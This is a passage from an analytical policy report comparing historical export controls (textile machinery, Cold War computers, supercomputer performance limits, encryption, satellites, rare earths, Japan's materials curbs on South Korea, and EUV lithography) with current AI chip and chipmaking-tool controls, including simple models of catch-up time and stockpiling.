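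Local craftsmen could build the machines once Slater had explained them, so the ban depended on keeping people like him in Britain. Parliament lifted the restrictions on emigration in 1824 and on machinery exports in 1843, under pressure from machine-makers who wanted foreign orders. Britain's lead in the industry lasted much longer than its monopoly on the machines, and in 1900 it still had more cotton spindles than any other country.

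The evidence comes mainly from testimony to parliamentary committees and from historians such as David Jeremy, who traced how textile technology crossed the Atlantic in *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981). These sources overrepresent successful transfers, since a worker who decided not to risk emigrating left no record. Many of the committees' witnesses also wanted the bans lifted.

### Computers and chips for the Soviet bloc

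In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee called CoCom to keep useful technology from the Soviet Union and its satellites. The members shared a list of restricted goods, and any of them could block another's sale. Until the mid-1980s almost every computer sold to a communist country needed approval, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The policy was never a complete ban. The Ford administration let Control Data sell computers to the Soviet oil and gas industries, but the Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled other sales.

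The West built a large lead in computing and kept it. In the mid-1980s the fastest computer in regular Soviet production, the Elbrus-2, had a peak speed of 94 million operations per second. The American Cray-1 had reached 160 million in 1976, and the Cray-2 of 1985 reached almost 2 billion. Soviet production was therefore more than nine years behind, and its fastest computer was about twenty times slower than the Cray-2.

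The control held for about four decades, until the Soviet bloc collapsed. Goodman and colleagues call it "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and found few cases in which a restricted country secretly acquired and used a fast Western computer. Only the United States and later Japan made such machines, which cost tens of millions of dollars and needed the manufacturer's engineers to keep them running. Soviet agencies did obtain and copy many Western chips, but by the time a factory could produce a copy, Western firms had usually moved on to newer designs. CoCom ended in 1994, when its members could no longer agree on which countries to restrict.

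*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that the Soviet bloc's collapse confirmed the "woeful state" of its technology. This is good evidence that the bloc was behind, but much weaker evidence that export controls were the cause. Soviet factories could not make fast, reliable chips in quantity, and central planning gave them little reason to improve. When Russian buyers could choose freely in the 1990s, they preferred imported workstations, and most Soviet supercomputer projects ended.

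### American limits on high-performance computers

The closest precedent for today's performance limits on AI chips began in 1984, when the United States and Japan agreed to control supercomputer sales together. They started with a list of about ten named machines, then replaced it in 1991 with a performance limit measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Like TPP, Mtops measured peak performance and took account of the bit length of the numbers being processed.

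| Date of decision | Limit |
|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops |
| January 1996 | 7,000 Mtops for civilian buyers in China, Russia, India and similar countries, 2,000 for military ones |
| July 1999 | 12,300 for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers in these countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
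| January 2002 | 190,000 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new measure |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in just over ten years, doubling about once a year. The entries are not strictly comparable, because those before 1996 defined a supercomputer, which foreign buyers could get only with safeguards such as round-the-clock surveillance, while the later ones marked the level above which countries of concern needed a licence.

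The American lead over China was large at the start. China's Galaxy-2, which passed its official tests in 1992, had a peak speed of 400 million operations per second, about what an American Cray had reached ten years earlier. But the government kept having to raise the export limit because ordinary American computers were getting faster. In 2004 a typical new desktop computer scored between 6,000 and 12,000 Mtops. Many of these computers would have needed a licence for export to China before July 1999. The 2002 limit of 190,000 Mtops matched the score of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

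Officials were slow to adjust the limits. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), which was not a statement by the main panel, called fixed limits for supercomputers obsolete and suggested indexing them. The government still left its 1996 limits unchanged for three and a half years, then raised them five times in 30 months.

Congress had made the controls harder to revise. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before selling China or Russia any computer above 2,000 Mtops, and required officials to inspect each one after delivery. The president could raise the notification level, but had to justify the change to Congress and wait six months. By January 2002 officials had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for computers too old to need a licence. President Clinton said as he left office that he favoured ending the controls, but the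 law required him to keep them. The AI OVERWATCH Act would freeze its definitions for two years, which could create a similar problem.

In 2006 the government changed the measure to trillions of 64-bit operations per second, with a higher weight for the specialised processors in traditional supercomputers (BIS, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Congress's audit office, the GAO, reported in *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) that 28 of the 29 computers that had needed licences since 2002 would no longer need one under the new measure. BIS was still raising the limit a decade later (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements*, 2016).

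### The floor of feasible control

Goodman and colleagues explained why the limit had to keep rising. They argued that at any time there is a level of performance below which control is no longer feasible, whatever officials want. That floor is the higher of two numbers:

floor = max(fastest uncontrollable machine on the market, fastest machine restricted countries already have)

A machine becomes uncontrollable gradually. It is harder to track if it is small, if thousands of customers own one, if dealers sell it without telling the manufacturer who bought it, and if it is cheap enough for a university department. Tracking also gets harder over time as owners resell it. Goodman and colleagues judged that a mid-range machine became uncontrollable about two years after launch.

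Buyers could also import a computer below the limit and upgrade it past the limit later, without the manufacturer knowing. In 1994 a Silicon Graphics computer with two processors cost $128,000, and the same model with 18 cost $1.2 million. An owner could upgrade the small version by switching it off, plugging in more processor boards and restarting it.

They put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by 1997 and more than 16,000 before 2000. A limit also needs a ceiling, because it is pointless if every important military use needs less computing than the limit allows. They found a group of weapons-design tasks starting at about 7,000 Mtops and a group of battlefield tasks, such as defence against cruise missiles, at about 10,000. They forecast that the floor would pass the first group by 1997 and the second around 1998. Some famous tasks were already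 far below the floor, such as the design of the F-22 fighter, which engineers had done on a 958-Mtops Cray.

The Commerce Department, which paid for the study, used it to justify the January 1996 limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) objected that the floor rested on judgement, with no evidence that anyone had lost track of the machines and no estimate of what tracking them would cost. For example, companies' guesses of how many machines it takes before tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. GAO also found that foreign suppliers were not filling the gap left by American controls. Two of the three Japanese makers said they had sold nothing to countries such as China and Russia, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls.

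The two sides were partly answering different questions. GAO looked for foreign sellers, while Goodman and colleagues were mainly worried about American machines being diverted after sale, as some were. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, illegally obtained at least 16 IBM computers, and an IBM subsidiary paid an $8.5 million fine. A Chinese military institute in Changsha got a Sun computer through a Hong Kong distributor and had to return it in 1997. But GAO found no evidence of secret upgrades.

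Two years later, GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) also concluded that the controls did not work, because engineers could link ordinary computers into clusters. Goodman and colleagues had treated this reason as secondary. GAO reported that engineers had built clusters with a combined performance of about 70,000 Mtops, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000, and that a research centre in India had built its own cluster. Clusters were imperfect substitutes for single machines because slow connections made them poor at tasks such as weather prediction, and officials at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building it.

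The American mass market did more to end the control than domestic industries in the restricted countries did. After American safeguards kept its scientists from using an imported Cray, India built a supercomputer called Param from commercially available chips and sold some of the machines abroad. By 1995, however, ordinary American multiprocessor computers had overtaken most or all machines designed in Russia, China and India, and all three countries increasingly relied on Western processors.

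This case has the best records of the five, because the limits, the products' specifications and the audits are all public. The records contain much less about the military effect. GAO repeatedly found that officials had not assessed what restricted countries could do with the computers. A 1998 follow-up by Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker. The three researchers had trouble finding any use that was vital to security, that a hostile country would probably pursue, and that was possible only with computers that could be controlled.

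### Strong encryption

In the early 1990s, American law treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could readily export mass-market products only if their secret keys were 40 bits or shorter, while American customers could use 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit one.

The United States had a lead in popular software but hardly any in the mathematics of encryption, much of which was public. The government had published a 56-bit encryption standard in 1977. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet.

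Faster computers made the encryption products allowed under the US export limit on key length insecure. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using about 250 workstations. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the US government let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a one-time review.

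Foreign competition helped persuade the US government to relax its export controls on encryption. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. The count does not show how many people used them. Most people use whatever comes with their software, so the rules probably delayed the spread of strong encryption even when anyone determined could get it.

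### Commercial satellites

From March 1999, American law treated commercial communications satellites as weapons, regardless of the foreign buyer. Congress made this change after allegations that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, might have passed technology to China while launching satellites on Chinese rockets.

American firms built most of the world's large communications satellites at the time, but European firms could build comparable ones. The rules also covered a European satellite if it contained restricted American parts. The French manufacturer Alcatel therefore designed a satellite without them, and a Chinese rocket launched one for a Hong Kong operator in 2005. China also built its own communications satellites and launched one for Nigeria in 2007, although it failed the following year. On that evidence, the rules kept China from getting modern satellites for about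 six years.

The Defense and State departments reported in 2012 that easing the controls would not harm national security. Congress allowed the change in 2013, and most commercial satellites left the weapons list in November 2014. The ban on exports to China remained, so American satellites still could not fly on Chinese rockets. Those launches had been the original concern. American manufacturers blamed the rules for their loss of market share after 1999, but telecoms companies also cut their spending sharply in those years, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

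### Why some controls lasted

| Case | Leader's lead at the start | How long the control held | What ended or preserved it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British textile machines | Years ahead in spinning | 16 years against American spinning mills; law repealed in 1843 | Skilled emigrants could rebuild the machines | Testimony and histories, which favour successful transfers |
| Computers for the Soviet bloc | Large, and still over nine years in the 1980s | About 40 years | Few suppliers, allied vetoes, weak Soviet chipmaking | Gap confirmed after 1991; cause uncertain |
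| US limits on fast computers | About ten years over China | Each limit for between a few months and four years | Mass-market American computers and clusters | Good on performance, poor on military effect |
| US limits on encryption | Small, and mostly in popular software | A few years at most | Public mathematics, free software, foreign products | Counts of products, few data on use |
| US rules on satellites | Small, with European rivals close | About six years against China | European satellites without American parts, and Chinese ones | Launches are public; lost sales disputed |

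The two computer cases make the most useful comparison, since the goods and most of the sellers were the same. The Soviet controls covered large machines that a few companies installed and serviced. By the mid-1990s, companies everywhere were buying computers of similar power built from mass-produced processors. Restricting finished computers then had little effect because nobody was restricting the parts.

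Agreement among allies makes export controls more effective only if the allies are the other suppliers. It was decisive for the fastest computers, which only the United States and Japan could make. It would have helped with satellites, because a European manufacturer supplied buyers that American companies could not. It could have done little about encryption, since a programmer anywhere could write the software from published descriptions. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is weaker than CoCom was because its members cannot veto one another's sales.

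What a buyer needs to make a copy matters just as much. In 1790, making a copy took one experienced mechanic and some craftsmen. A Soviet engineer with a stolen chip still needed a factory that could make it reliably, and the Soviet Union never caught up in building such factories.

### How AI chips compare

AI chips look most like the Soviet case in how few companies can make them. TSMC makes most of the best ones using ASML's machines, and the governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands have largely cooperated with Washington. Unlike European satellite-makers in 2005, TSMC and ASML cannot easily design out American technology. But China has a far stronger industry than the Soviet Union had, with large private customers and access to most of the world's markets. It can also hire experienced people, much as American mills did. Liang Mong Song, co-chief executive of the Chinese chipmaker SMIC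 since 2017, was a senior engineer at TSMC. Since October 2022, Washington has tried to limit such help by requiring Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced chip production in China.

AI chips should be hard to control under the tests that Goodman and colleagues proposed, because the chips are small, intermediaries resell them and buyers can link thousands of them. But unlike in the 1990s, the United States now restricts the processor itself, so a Chinese company cannot legally assemble a powerful cluster by buying processors one at a time.

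Quantity also matters far more now. Sixteen IBM computers were worth smuggling to a weapons laboratory, whereas 16 AI chips would make no difference to a company training a frontier model. The Huawei 910C's TPP of about 12,000 is above the 2022 limit of 4,800, so by the 1995 definition that limit is below the floor. The limit still restricts China because Huawei cannot make enough chips. The floor for AI chips therefore needs to account for both how many chips a country can get and how good the best one is.

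American policy has also loosened more slowly this time. If the TPP limit of 4,800 had doubled every year from October 2022, as the limit on computers did in the 1990s, it would have passed the TPP of Nvidia's B300 in the spring of 2026. The limit would have grown faster than Nvidia's chips, for which Del Sozzo and colleagues found a doubling time of 1.43 years, so the gap between permitted and restricted chips would have closed.

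Encryption is a better precedent for open-weight models than for chips, because anyone can copy encryption software or an open-weight model at almost no cost. The satellite case suggests that controls on chipmaking tools could lead buyers to replace American suppliers with Japanese, Dutch and Chinese ones. In 2016 BIS dropped a control on one type of etching machine because comparable equipment was available elsewhere.

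Five cases cannot give a base rate for how often such controls last. All five are well known and have clear stories, while controls that quietly worked or lapsed are less likely to appear on any list. "Lasting" also means something different in each case, since governments ended some controls because they had failed and others because they no longer wanted them. Even if the five were a random sample and one of them had lasted for decades, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from under 1% to about 72%. The cases are also not independent, because the Soviet and high-performance computer controls overlapped in the 1980s, and three of the five were American policies of the 1990s, when the US government faced the same industry lobbying and arguments about China.

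## Restrictions where technology changes slowly

American export limits on computers weakened in the 1990s because ordinary computers kept getting faster. Some other restricted goods hardly change. A kilogram of neodymium oxide refined in 2010 does the same job as one refined today, so restrictions on it should last longer because no new generation can make them obsolete. But a product that stays the same is also easier to copy, and some of these restrictions lost most of their effect within a few years.

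### China's rare earths

Rare earths are 17 metals with very similar chemistry. Magnets account for about 95% of the value of rare earths used in industry. The strongest magnets contain neodymium and praseodymium, often with a little dysprosium or terbium, and are used in electric cars, wind turbines and weapons. In the 1980s the United States dominated production, mainly through the Mountain Pass mine in California. Mountain Pass stopped producing in 2002, and by 2010 China supplied over 90% of the world's rare earths. *Politics, markets, and rare commodities* (Vekasi, 2018) attributes China's rise to lower costs, weak environmental rules and state investment.

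In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near islands that both countries claim. Japanese companies then reported that they couldn't get rare earths out of Chinese ports. Beijing denied imposing a ban, and some scholars doubt there was one, since China had also cut its export quotas by almost 40% that year. But all 31 rare earth traders that answered a Japanese government survey reported difficulties. Japan released the captain within days of the press reports.

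The Japanese government then subsidised 160 projects with about $513 million. Most aimed to reduce rare earth use, find substitutes or recycle, and only seven looked for new suppliers. Japan also invested $250 million in the Australian mining company Lynas in 2011, according to CSIS's *China’s Rare Earth Campaign Against Japan* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) reports in *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* that these policies cut Japan's demand for rare earths to 30% below its 2010 level.

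China's share of Japan's imports fell from over 90% to about 60% by early 2018. The United States faced similar market conditions without the political threat and diversified less. Vekasi concludes that the threat drove Japan's effort to diversify more than quotas or prices did.

Japan's progress in reducing its dependence on China then stalled. China supplied 63% of Japan's rare earth metal imports in 2024, according to CSIS, and 66% in 2025, according to Global Times' *Rare-earth export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization' nuclear ambitions* (2026). *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (2026) reports that China provided 1,127 of the 1,478 tonnes Japan imported in January 2026, or 76%. These figures may not all count the same products. Some of Japan's imports from Vietnam also came from Chinese mines, so its dependence on China was probably higher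 throughout than the shares above suggest.

| China's share of | Before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| World rare earth mining | over 90% (2010) | 69% (2025) |
| Refining of magnet rare earths | over 90% (2023) | 85% (2025) |
| Magnet production | about 50% (2005) | 94% (2024) |
| Japan's rare earth imports | over 90% (2010) | 66% (2025) |

China's share of rare earth mining fell because other countries opened mines, but much of their ore still goes to China. The US Geological Survey summary *Rare Earths* (Johnston, 2026) estimates the output of Burma, Thailand and three smaller producers from China's import records. These five producers together mined about 30,000 tonnes in 2025, a quarter of the rare earths mined outside China.

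### Why refining is hard to leave

Refiners have to separate metals that behave almost identically. They dissolve the mixture and pass it between two liquids, and each pass slightly concentrates one metal relative to its neighbour. For neodymium and praseodymium, one pass changes the ratio by a factor of roughly 1.5. To split them into two streams, each 99.9% pure, a plant has to change the ratio about a million-fold, which takes at least 34 passes (1.5^34 ≈ 1 million). Ore contains many more such pairs, so a full refinery needs hundreds of tanks.

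Experience matters a lot in separating rare earths and making magnets from them. The IEA reports gaps outside China in the basic data for separation and in the practical knowledge needed to make magnets to industrial standards. Few companies outside China make the equipment, and delivery can take several years. China has also banned exports of its refining technology since 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains*.

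Refining also produces toxic sludge, and many ores contain thorium and uranium, which end up in the waste. Companies outside China usually face stricter environmental rules and slower permits.

Low prices have done as much as chemistry to keep rivals out of rare-earth refining. A refinery that makes the metals magnet-makers want must also produce large amounts of cerium and lanthanum, which sold for less than $2 a kilogram in 2025, while neodymium-praseodymium oxide averaged $69. Molycorp reopened the Mountain Pass mine when prices were high and went bankrupt in 2015 after they collapsed. The present owner, MP Materials, has a ten-year price floor of $110 a kilogram from the US Defense Department, according to BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a Bank of Finland review. That is about 60% above the 2025 average for neodymium-praseodymium oxide.

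Buyers could afford to pay more for rare earths. These make up less than 1% of a car's value, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026), so doubling their price would add less than 1% to a carmaker's costs. But a carmaker that pays extra while its competitors don't is at a disadvantage until supply is next cut off, and nobody knows when that will happen. This is why most new refineries outside China depend on governments.

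A refinery takes years to start producing, even with funding. Lynas already had a mine and a partly built refinery in Malaysia when Japan invested in 2011, but it didn't produce its first refined rare earths until 2013.

### China's controls since 2023

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in 2023. It banned exports of both metals and antimony to the United States in December 2024, just after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, China required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Exports fell so sharply that some carmakers in the United States and Europe cut production or closed plants for a time. Beijing later granted licences and exports recovered.

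In October 2025 China added five more rare earths to its export controls and claimed control over foreign-made products that contain Chinese rare earths or rely on Chinese technology, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. It suspended these measures a month later as part of a truce with Washington. The suspension was due to end in November 2026 but was extended by two months, according to Fitzgerald's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). The truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. The ordinary licensing requirements still apply, so Beijing can slow exports without announcing new restrictions.

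In January 2026, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that an attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, China banned exports to Japan of goods that could strengthen Japan's military. Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals* found no shipments of dysprosium or terbium to Japan in Chinese trade data after that. China's exports of yttrium, which protects parts in jet engines and chipmaking equipment, fell from 888 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to about 18 tonnes in the same months of 2026. The price outside China reached about $1,150 a kilogram, 179 times its level two years earlier, according to Dünya's *Çin kritik metal sevkiyatını kıstı* (2026). TG&VN's *Xuất khẩu đất hiếm của Trung Quốc sang Nhật Bản giảm 98%* (2026) reports that Japan's government denies the country will run out.

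China still exports some rare earths to Japan. *日經：中國對日本上半年稀土出口較去年同期暴跌50% 鏑和鋱歸零* (王, 2026) relays a Nikkei report that Beijing sometimes grants licences when a shortage is about to stop a Japanese car factory. Someone involved in the trade told Nikkei that the aim was to keep Japanese firms buying from China while encouraging them to lobby their own government. This rationing probably also discourages investment in new refineries, because investors cannot be sure the shortage will last.

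Rare earth supply from outside China is growing from a very low base. American output of refined rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tonnes in 2022 to about 8,900 in 2025, and Malaysia also expanded. The IEA expects China's refining share to fall to 70% by 2035 if companies finish their planned projects on time. Progress is slower for heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. The United States still imported all it used in 2025, and no American company produced them steadily on a commercial scale, according to Johnston's *Rare Earths (Heavy)* (2026). Japan plans to start collecting 350 tonnes of seabed mud a day in February 2027, from about 6,000 metres down, to find out whether the rare earths in it are worth extracting, according to The Business Times' *Japan’s seabed discovery is a message for Indo-Pacific rare earth sustainability* (2026).

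### Japan's limits on materials for South Korea

Japan has used the same kind of pressure itself. In July 2019 it began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials that Korean chip and display makers needed: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers; photoresist for the newest machines, a light-sensitive coating that takes the pattern of a circuit; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible screens. Japan said South Korea had been careless in controlling sensitive goods. Seoul called the rule retaliation for court rulings in 2018 that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War.

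Samsung and SK hynix drew on their stocks and looked for other suppliers. The South Korean company Soulbrain expanded its production of very pure liquid hydrogen fluoride within about six months, and SK Materials began making hydrogen fluoride gas in 2020. Samsung bought some photoresist from Belgium, and the American company DuPont agreed to produce it in South Korea. The South Korean government increased its spending on materials research.

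South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, a drop of 86%. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023, when relations improved, but most of that trade had gone. Korean trade statistics put Japan's share of imports at roughly:

| Material | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 42% | 8% |
| Photoresist | 93% | 77% |
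| Fluorinated polyimide | 45% | 33% |

These customs categories are broader than the grades Japan restricted. The Belgian photoresist came from a joint venture with a Japanese company, JSR, so Japanese firms kept more of the photoresist business than the table shows.

Hydrogen fluoride was easy to replace because a Korean supplier that already made lower grades had a fixed purity target to reach. Photoresist makers adjust their recipes to each factory's process and change them with each generation of chips, so a newcomer has to keep working with the customer for years. Japan kept its lead in photoresist, the faster-changing product.

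The case is weaker evidence about outright bans, because Japan went on granting licences, including one for photoresist about a month after the rule took effect. Korean companies were mostly responding to the risk of a cut-off, and that was enough for Japan's hydrogen fluoride makers to lose most of their Korean sales.

### ASML's monopoly

EUV lithography machines change much more slowly than the AI chips they help to make. The machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The previous generation uses 193-nanometre light, which chipmakers adopted in the early 2000s and still use for most layers.

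Researchers at the Japanese telecoms company NTT projected the first images with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the mid-1980s. American national laboratories developed the technology further in the 1990s with money from Intel and other chipmakers, and ASML joined the programme in 1999. ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the machines in mass production until about 2019. By its own account, ASML spent more than €6 billion on EUV over 17 years. Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in the company in 2012 and helped pay for the research.

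The light itself caused most of the delay. The machine produces it by hitting about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second with a powerful laser. Air and glass absorb the light, so the process takes place in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror absorbs about 30% of the light that reaches it, so after 11 reflections only about 2% (0.7^11) is left to print the chip. The light source therefore has to be very powerful.

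ASML buys most of these parts from other companies. It has about 5,000 suppliers, and a few of them are as hard to replace as ASML. Two German companies, Zeiss and Trumpf, make the mirrors and the lasers, respectively. ASML bought Cymer, an American maker of light sources, in 2013, and later bought a quarter of Zeiss's chip-optics business. A rival would need its own equivalents of all these suppliers and would have to pay for years of work before it sold a machine.

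Few companies would have reason to try to compete with ASML in EUV lithography. ASML sells roughly 50 EUV machines a year to about five chipmakers, which have built their production around them. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once led the lithography market, both worked on EUV and gave up. ASML had already taken the lead from Nikon in the 2000s, when the industry began putting a film of water between the lens and the wafer and ASML delivered such machines first. Newcomers can therefore get a chance to take the lead even in slow industries, but in lithography that chance has come only once every decade or two.

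ASML was the only company selling EUV machines when the Dutch government held up the company's first sale to China in 2019, and it still is. The restriction has not led any private company to compete with ASML. The only serious attempt to build a rival machine is a prototype from China's government, which is less concerned with profit than private companies are.

### Fixed and moving targets

How quickly a follower catches up depends on both sides' rate of improvement:

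years to catch up = log(leader's performance / follower's) / (log *F* − log *L*)

Suppose a follower starts at a quarter of the leader's performance and improves by 30% a year. If the leader doesn't improve, as with a refined metal, the follower catches up in 5.3 years. The throughput of ASML's standard EUV machines rose by roughly 8% a year, from about 125 wafers an hour in 2017 to about 220 in 2024. If the leader improves at that rate, the follower needs 7.5 years. If the leader improves by 62% a year, as with Nvidia's chips, the follower never catches up, although it matches the leader's current chip in 5.3 years.

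A follower that matches the leader's quality still does not win customers if its costs remain higher, as they do at rare earth refineries outside China. Where technology changes slowly, the leader therefore keeps its position mostly through lower costs, and a government can overcome that advantage by subsidizing a competitor for long enough. Nvidia's rivals have no fixed standard to reach with subsidies because its chips keep improving, but each new generation gives them an opening if Nvidia makes a mistake or customers' needs change.

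Stockpiling before an expected ban would cost a magnet-maker far less than an AI developer. A magnet-maker that uses 100 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year would pay about $14 million at 2025 prices to buy two years' supply at once. An AI developer that normally buys 100,000 of the newest chips a year would pay at least $7.6 billion for two years' supply, because Nvidia's customers pay $38,000 or more for a B300.

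The magnet-maker's stock covers its needs completely for two years and then runs out. The developer's chips are never used up, so what matters is how their compute compares with what it would have bought by then without the ban:

| Year of the ban | Metal: share of the year's needs covered | Chips: compute compared with buying 100,000 of the newest each year | Chips: compute compared with purchases that grow 2.5-fold a year |
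|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 200% | 200% |
| 2 | 100% | 76% | 57% |
| 3 | 0% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 0% | 21% | 8% |

The developer is better off than usual for the first year, because it has next year's chips early, but by the second year it is behind. To match compute purchases that grow 2.5-fold a year, it would have needed to buy 350,000 chips at the start, instead of 200,000, to last through the second year, and 975,000 to last through the third.

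Stockpiling the metal carries a price risk instead. Neodymium-praseodymium oxide fell from $124 a kilogram in 2022 to $55 in 2024, so a company that stocked up at the peak lost more than half its money on paper, though it could still make as many magnets. If the ban comes, the price will probably rise, as yttrium's did. The IEA estimates that storing a year's worth of exposed magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net operating cost of about $200 million. The stockpile would give a government time to negotiate or to finish a plant it had already started, but China would still dominate refining.

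### Tools compared with chips

Chipmaking tools change faster than metals but more slowly than AI chips, so controls on them should go out of date slowly. The Dutch government, which refuses to let ASML sell EUV machines to China, has not had to set a new technical limit for them since 2019 because there is still no better way to print the smallest features. Officials have repeatedly rewritten the limits on AI chips over the same period.

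However, stockpiled tools also stay useful. A lithography machine from 2022 can keep printing chips for many years if someone services it. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to about 41% in 2024, partly because Chinese factories bought older DUV machines before the rules tightened. SMIC's 7-nanometre production already depends on such purchases. Controls on tools therefore work best when they start before the buyer has stocked up, or when they also cover repairs, as the proposed MATCH Act would.

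If China caught up, controls on tools would also be less likely to regain their effect than controls on chips. A Huawei chip that matched Nvidia's H200 would still be behind Nvidia's newer chips, and Huawei would have to catch up again. But if China built an EUV machine as good as ASML's 2019 model, it could use that machine for a decade or more, and the control would never recover most of its effect. Controls on DUV machines are closer to losing their effect this way than controls on EUV machines, since Nikon also makes DUV machines and a Chinese company has begun to.

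Tool controls will probably outlast chip controls, particularly for EUV. But the ban on EUV sales has lasted only about seven years, less than half the time ASML took to develop the machine. It is therefore too early to know how long China will take to build its own, with government backing and the knowledge that such a machine can work.
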